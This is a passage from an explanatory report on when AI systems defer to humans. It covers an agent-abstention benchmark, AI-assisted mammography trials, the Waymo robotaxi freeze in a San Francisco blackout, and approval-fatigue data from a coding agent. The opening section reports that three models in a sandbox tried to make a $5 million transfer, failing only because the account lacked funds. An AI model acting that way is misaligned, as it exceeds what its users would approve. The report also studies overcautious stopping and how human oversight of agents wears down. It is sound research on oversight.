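### What sandboxes and model judges can show

A sandbox lets researchers change one detail and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which they could not safely do with real bank accounts. They can also check its log to see whether an agent held back or tried to act and failed. When a user asked for a transfer of $5 million from a personal account, three models tried to send it, and the transfer failed only because the account held $4,825. The balance did not change, so checking it alone would not have revealed the attempts.

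A sandbox can't show how often agents in real work face situations where they should stop before acting, or how well they handle them. AgentAbstain's sandboxes change only when the agent does something, whereas in a real office a colleague may cancel a booking or lock a file while the agent is working. They also have far fewer tools than many companies' systems. ToolEmu is even less realistic, because a language model simulates its tools' outputs.

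The correct answers in AgentAbstain are partly matters of opinion. GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and both models were also tested. Human reviewers rated between 92% and 98% of the pairs they sampled as well designed. There is no human score for comparison, so nobody knows how close to 100% a careful person would score.

The model judge seems reliable enough for broad conclusions. It disagreed with the majority of human reviewers on 4 of 200 replies in one check and 2 of 80 in another. Replacing the judge changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's paired accuracy to 55% or 64%, depending on the replacement. Scores are also subject to chance, since each model attempted each task only once in the main test. When GPT-5.5 ran the whole set three times, its result changed on about a fifth of the pairs, though its overall score stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%. The gap between acting and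 abstaining is too large to be explained by judge error or chance, but either could also produce differences of a few points between models.

Qwen3-32B judged the quitting experiments and was also one of the models tested. The results depend more on its judgments than AgentAbstain's results do on GPT-5.4's, because Qwen3-32B rated both safety and helpfulness, and there was no log of forbidden actions to check its ratings against.

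AgentAbstain also ends each task when the agent asks a question, and counts the question as a success. It therefore can't show whether an answer would have let the agent finish the job, or how many questions a real user would put up with.

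## Field studies of human fallback in clinics, robotaxis and coding tools

When a deployed system refers a decision to a person, the outcome depends on how many other requests are waiting and how much attention that person has left. Breast screening, driverless taxis and coding agents all rely on people this way, but the time people have to respond differs greatly.

### Breast screening in Germany

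Germany's screening programme offers mammograms (breast X-rays) to women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so most of the work is confirming that nothing is wrong.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied Vara MG, a program that helps with this sorting. The study, known as PRAIM and published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara MG tags an examination "normal" if it looks clearly unsuspicious. If an examination looks highly suspicious but a radiologist judges it to be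 unsuspicious, the program's "safety net" shows an alert, marks the region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The program does not classify the remaining examinations.

The AI group consists of women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the program. The program tagged 59.4% of examinations in this group as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%, which left about 39% to the radiologists alone. The radiologists also read the tagged and safety-net examinations, so the program never made a final decision. In the deferral theorems, by contrast, the system's answer stands unless the system defers.

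The table compares the AI group with a control group in which neither radiologist used the program. The adjusted figures account for differences in the examinations and in the radiologists who read them.

| Measure | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
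| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists using the program found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women, but that difference could be due to chance. Without adjustment, they found 8% more cancers and recalled 16% more women. Both results therefore depend heavily on whether the adjustment is right.

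### Why the comparison needed correcting

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the program. When they chose, their worklist already showed which examinations were tagged normal. Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations with the program and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better zoom tools and made joint discussions easier.

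The AI group therefore had a higher share of easy examinations, with 59.4% tagged normal against 53.3% in the control group. Radiologists found cancer in 0.17 per 1,000 examinations tagged normal and 14.2 per 1,000 of the others. At those rates, they would have found about 5.9 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group even if the program had no effect.

Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and changed their analysis plan during data collection. The new analysis adjusts for the program's tag and the combination of radiologists, and gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. As a check, they applied it to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the analysis can adjust only for factors the researchers know about. If some radiologists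 also chose their software by how difficult an image looked, the tag would not fully capture that.

Random assignment removes the problem, because neither the radiologist nor the patient chooses the group. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women. Its later results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

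The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44%. That reduction implies that about 12% of examinations still had two readers. PRAIM and MASAI both found more cancers when a program was used, but MASAI does not directly confirm PRAIM's estimate because it tested a different program and a different rule for involving people. The review advises against using its pooled estimate from three trials because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

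Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have spread, and finding them can lead to needless treatment. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result. Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to count them.

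HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the MASAI trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that one reader plus the program does no worse than two readers on this measure. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the program reduces interval cancers.

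### How a reassuring tag affects the reader

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Reading the tagged examinations faster saves time where the risk is lowest, but it may make radiologists miss some of the few cancers among them. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where radiologists read without the program, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The counts are small and the groups were not randomized, so this is only weak evidence that the tag lowers vigilance.

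The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times to examinations they had just judged unsuspicious, and they changed their minds in 1,077 cases. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all those in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. The reading workload would fall by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, recalls would be 15% lower and detection would still be 16.7% higher. This scenario is the one that resembles true deferral, but its results were calculated from existing data. The estimate accounts for losing the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but not for any cancers that both the radiologists and the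 program missed.

### Thresholds tuned on past records

Any system that defers to a human needs thresholds for doing so, and designers usually set them using past cases. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is an early medical example. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it needs three facts about each past case: an existing AI model's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis. It never needs the medical images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

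CoDoC compares the model's accuracy with the clinicians' at each level of model confidence. Suppose the model was right in 70% of past cases with a confidence near 0.5, and clinicians were right in 88%. CoDoC would defer new cases with similar scores to a clinician. If the model was right in 99.5% of past cases with a confidence near 0.02, and clinicians in 98%, CoDoC would accept the model's answer for new cases near that score. This is the optimal deferral rule from the theory, except that it uses only the confidence score instead of a full description of the case.

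On historical mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical process without missing more cancers. In simulations, it also left clinicians with two-thirds fewer cases to read. Dvijotham and Cemgil stress that the research was theoretical and did not take place in real clinics.

Thresholds from past records may not suit new patients or machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported that when a Google mammography system ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without affecting care, the data differed enough from earlier data that the thresholds needed resetting. Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version of one program gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at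 screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" can therefore select different cases after an update.

CoDoC's records also come from clinicians who did not know that the case was difficult for a machine. The rule assumes they would do equally well if they knew.

### Telling people that a model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with 198 people, who judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, but was told about the deferral for only half of them. The researchers also varied whether people saw the model's best guess. The table shows how often people were right. The bottom row is calculated from the averages in the paper.

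| | Told that the model deferred | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Model's guess hidden | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| Model's guess shown | about 59% | about 56% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it would have guessed. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the guess did more harm than good because the images the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its guess raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, people were often unsure, and seeing its guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

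The low scores also show that an expert's average accuracy can be misleading. In the records used to tune the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time, yet the people in the experiment never averaged more than 62% on deferred images. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since these were different people and Bondi and colleagues had chosen images so that the model was right on exactly half. But a deferral system selects hard cases, so its designers need to know how accurate experts are on those cases. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the messages to have the same effects in other tasks or with more expert readers.

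A deferral rule can also affect people by changing the mix of cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first measured how uneven this mix can become. They applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In a set of galaxy images, making one type of galaxy rare in training raised its share of the deferred images from about half to about 90% with two of the methods.

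They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both types, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 10%. People were right 75% of the time with the even mix, but only 65% and 66% with the uneven ones. They did worse on whichever type was more common. Accuracy on smooth galaxies, for example, was 72% with the even mix and 62% when 90% were smooth.

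This is the reverse of a well-known problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after a run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. The explanation is tentative, and the participants were amateurs who received no feedback. Still, both experiments undermine the deferral theorems' assumption that the expert's chance of being right on a given case is fixed. If changing the rule also changes the expert's accuracy, a rule that is optimal on past records may not be optimal once people work under it.

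### Why the taxis asked for help in San Francisco

A radiologist can leave a difficult mammogram until the next morning, but a driverless taxi at a junction needs an answer within seconds. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the power cut of 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks at dark traffic lights early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution". The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a human answers these checks.

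During the blackout, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo has not said how many cars sent requests or how long they waited. It reported that its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, but not how many of those crossings involved help from staff.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, almost none have to wait. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes.

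Stopped cars may also hold up other cars, which makes the delays harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may then need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Waymo brought the parked cars back to their depots in waves before resuming service on Sunday evening.

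Waymo meant its software update for regional outages to help its cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights have failed. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and extend its training for police, firefighters and other first responders. It has kept the confirmation checks but said it was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Better information should reduce the number of requests during an outage, when staff are least able to answer them. But a car that sends fewer requests makes more decisions without human help. That is an improvement only if those decisions are good enough, and the later incidents on California's freeways give reason to doubt that they are. Hiring enough staff for the worst day would avoid this trade-off, but most of them would have little to do on ordinary days.

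### When a stopped car is not safe

SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At lower levels of automation, a person in the car may have to bring the vehicle to this state. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so the system must be able to do it alone.

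A minimal risk condition still carries some risk, which depends on where the car stops. The standard allows a car to stop in its current lane or move out of traffic. A car with a serious fault may have to stop in its lane because driving to the kerb would be more dangerous. A car waiting for confirmation at a junction has only paused its trip, so it has not necessarily reached a minimal risk condition. Waymo's later instruction to pull over and park came closer to one.

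The definition also concerns the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can do harm without one, for example by delaying emergency vehicles. In San Francisco, police were already directing traffic at some junctions, and the city had asked residents to stay at home so that emergency services could get through. Waymo said it parked its cars partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles.

The harm also depends on how many cars stop. One taxi waiting at a dark junction delays a few drivers, but dozens on the same main roads can block a route that none would block alone. A designer who tests each car separately could conclude that stopping is the safest choice every time and still produce a dangerous result for the city. The guarantee without a mentor assumes a harmless default, and in this case that assumption fails.

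### How often coding agents stop to ask

A coding agent that waits for an answer seldom endangers anyone, but it takes up its user's time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people handle this delay with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent at that time asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it was working.

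New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

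The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as classified by Claude itself.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
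| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops are queries as the theorems on mentors define them, since the agent continues with the task once it has the answer. Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. The data do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have affected how often the agent asked.

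Anthropic also analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which is probably an overestimate because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, which are the hardest to check. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, and interrupting the agent afterwards could not undo those.

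### Whether approval requests wear out attention

Asking for approval before each action should prevent such mistakes if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. A better test is whether users notice a dangerous command.

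A research company working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

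Repeated requests may have worn down testers' attention and caused the decline, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. These testers may never have treated the requests as a safety check. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who did as well as the average tester would stop one or two of the ten dangerous commands in 10,000 requests.

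The testers had none of their own files at stake in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it replaced manual approval with an automatic check as the default setting. Commenting on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant requests will not produce safe behaviour.

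Users rejected 39% of the agent's whole plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans come up less often and give users more to judge, so the difference suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, more substantial questions. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures do not show that they would notice a dangerous step within one.

People who tire of an agent's requests may also turn off its permission checks. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with these checks fully off. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up with less supervision than one that asks only when it matters.

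### Keeping people ready

Organisations often introduce these systems because they have too few people. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. A screening programme this short of staff would probably not keep the radiologists freed by automation in reserve. If a clinic used the PRAIM tags to remove 56.7% of readings and employed only enough radiologists for the rest, a software failure would leave them with 2.3 times their normal workload. Most of these cases could wait, unlike the taxis, but the delay would postpone diagnosis for women with cancer.

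Cancers would also make up a larger share of the examinations left to radiologists, about 14 in 1,000 compared with 6 in 1,000 when they read everything. Radiologists would get less practice with ordinary images, and the galaxy experiment suggests that a different mix of cases can itself affect judgement. PRAIM could not measure either effect because its radiologists still read every examination.

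Evidence that people do better with a machine's help doesn't show how well they would do without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. MASAI compared readers who had the program with readers who did not, but did not test how the first group would perform if the program suddenly failed. Waymo's planned change raises a similar question about its remote staff. If its cars handle most junctions with failed traffic lights alone, staff will see fewer of these junctions in an ordinary month, and the requests that still reach them in the next blackout will be the hardest for the cars to handle.
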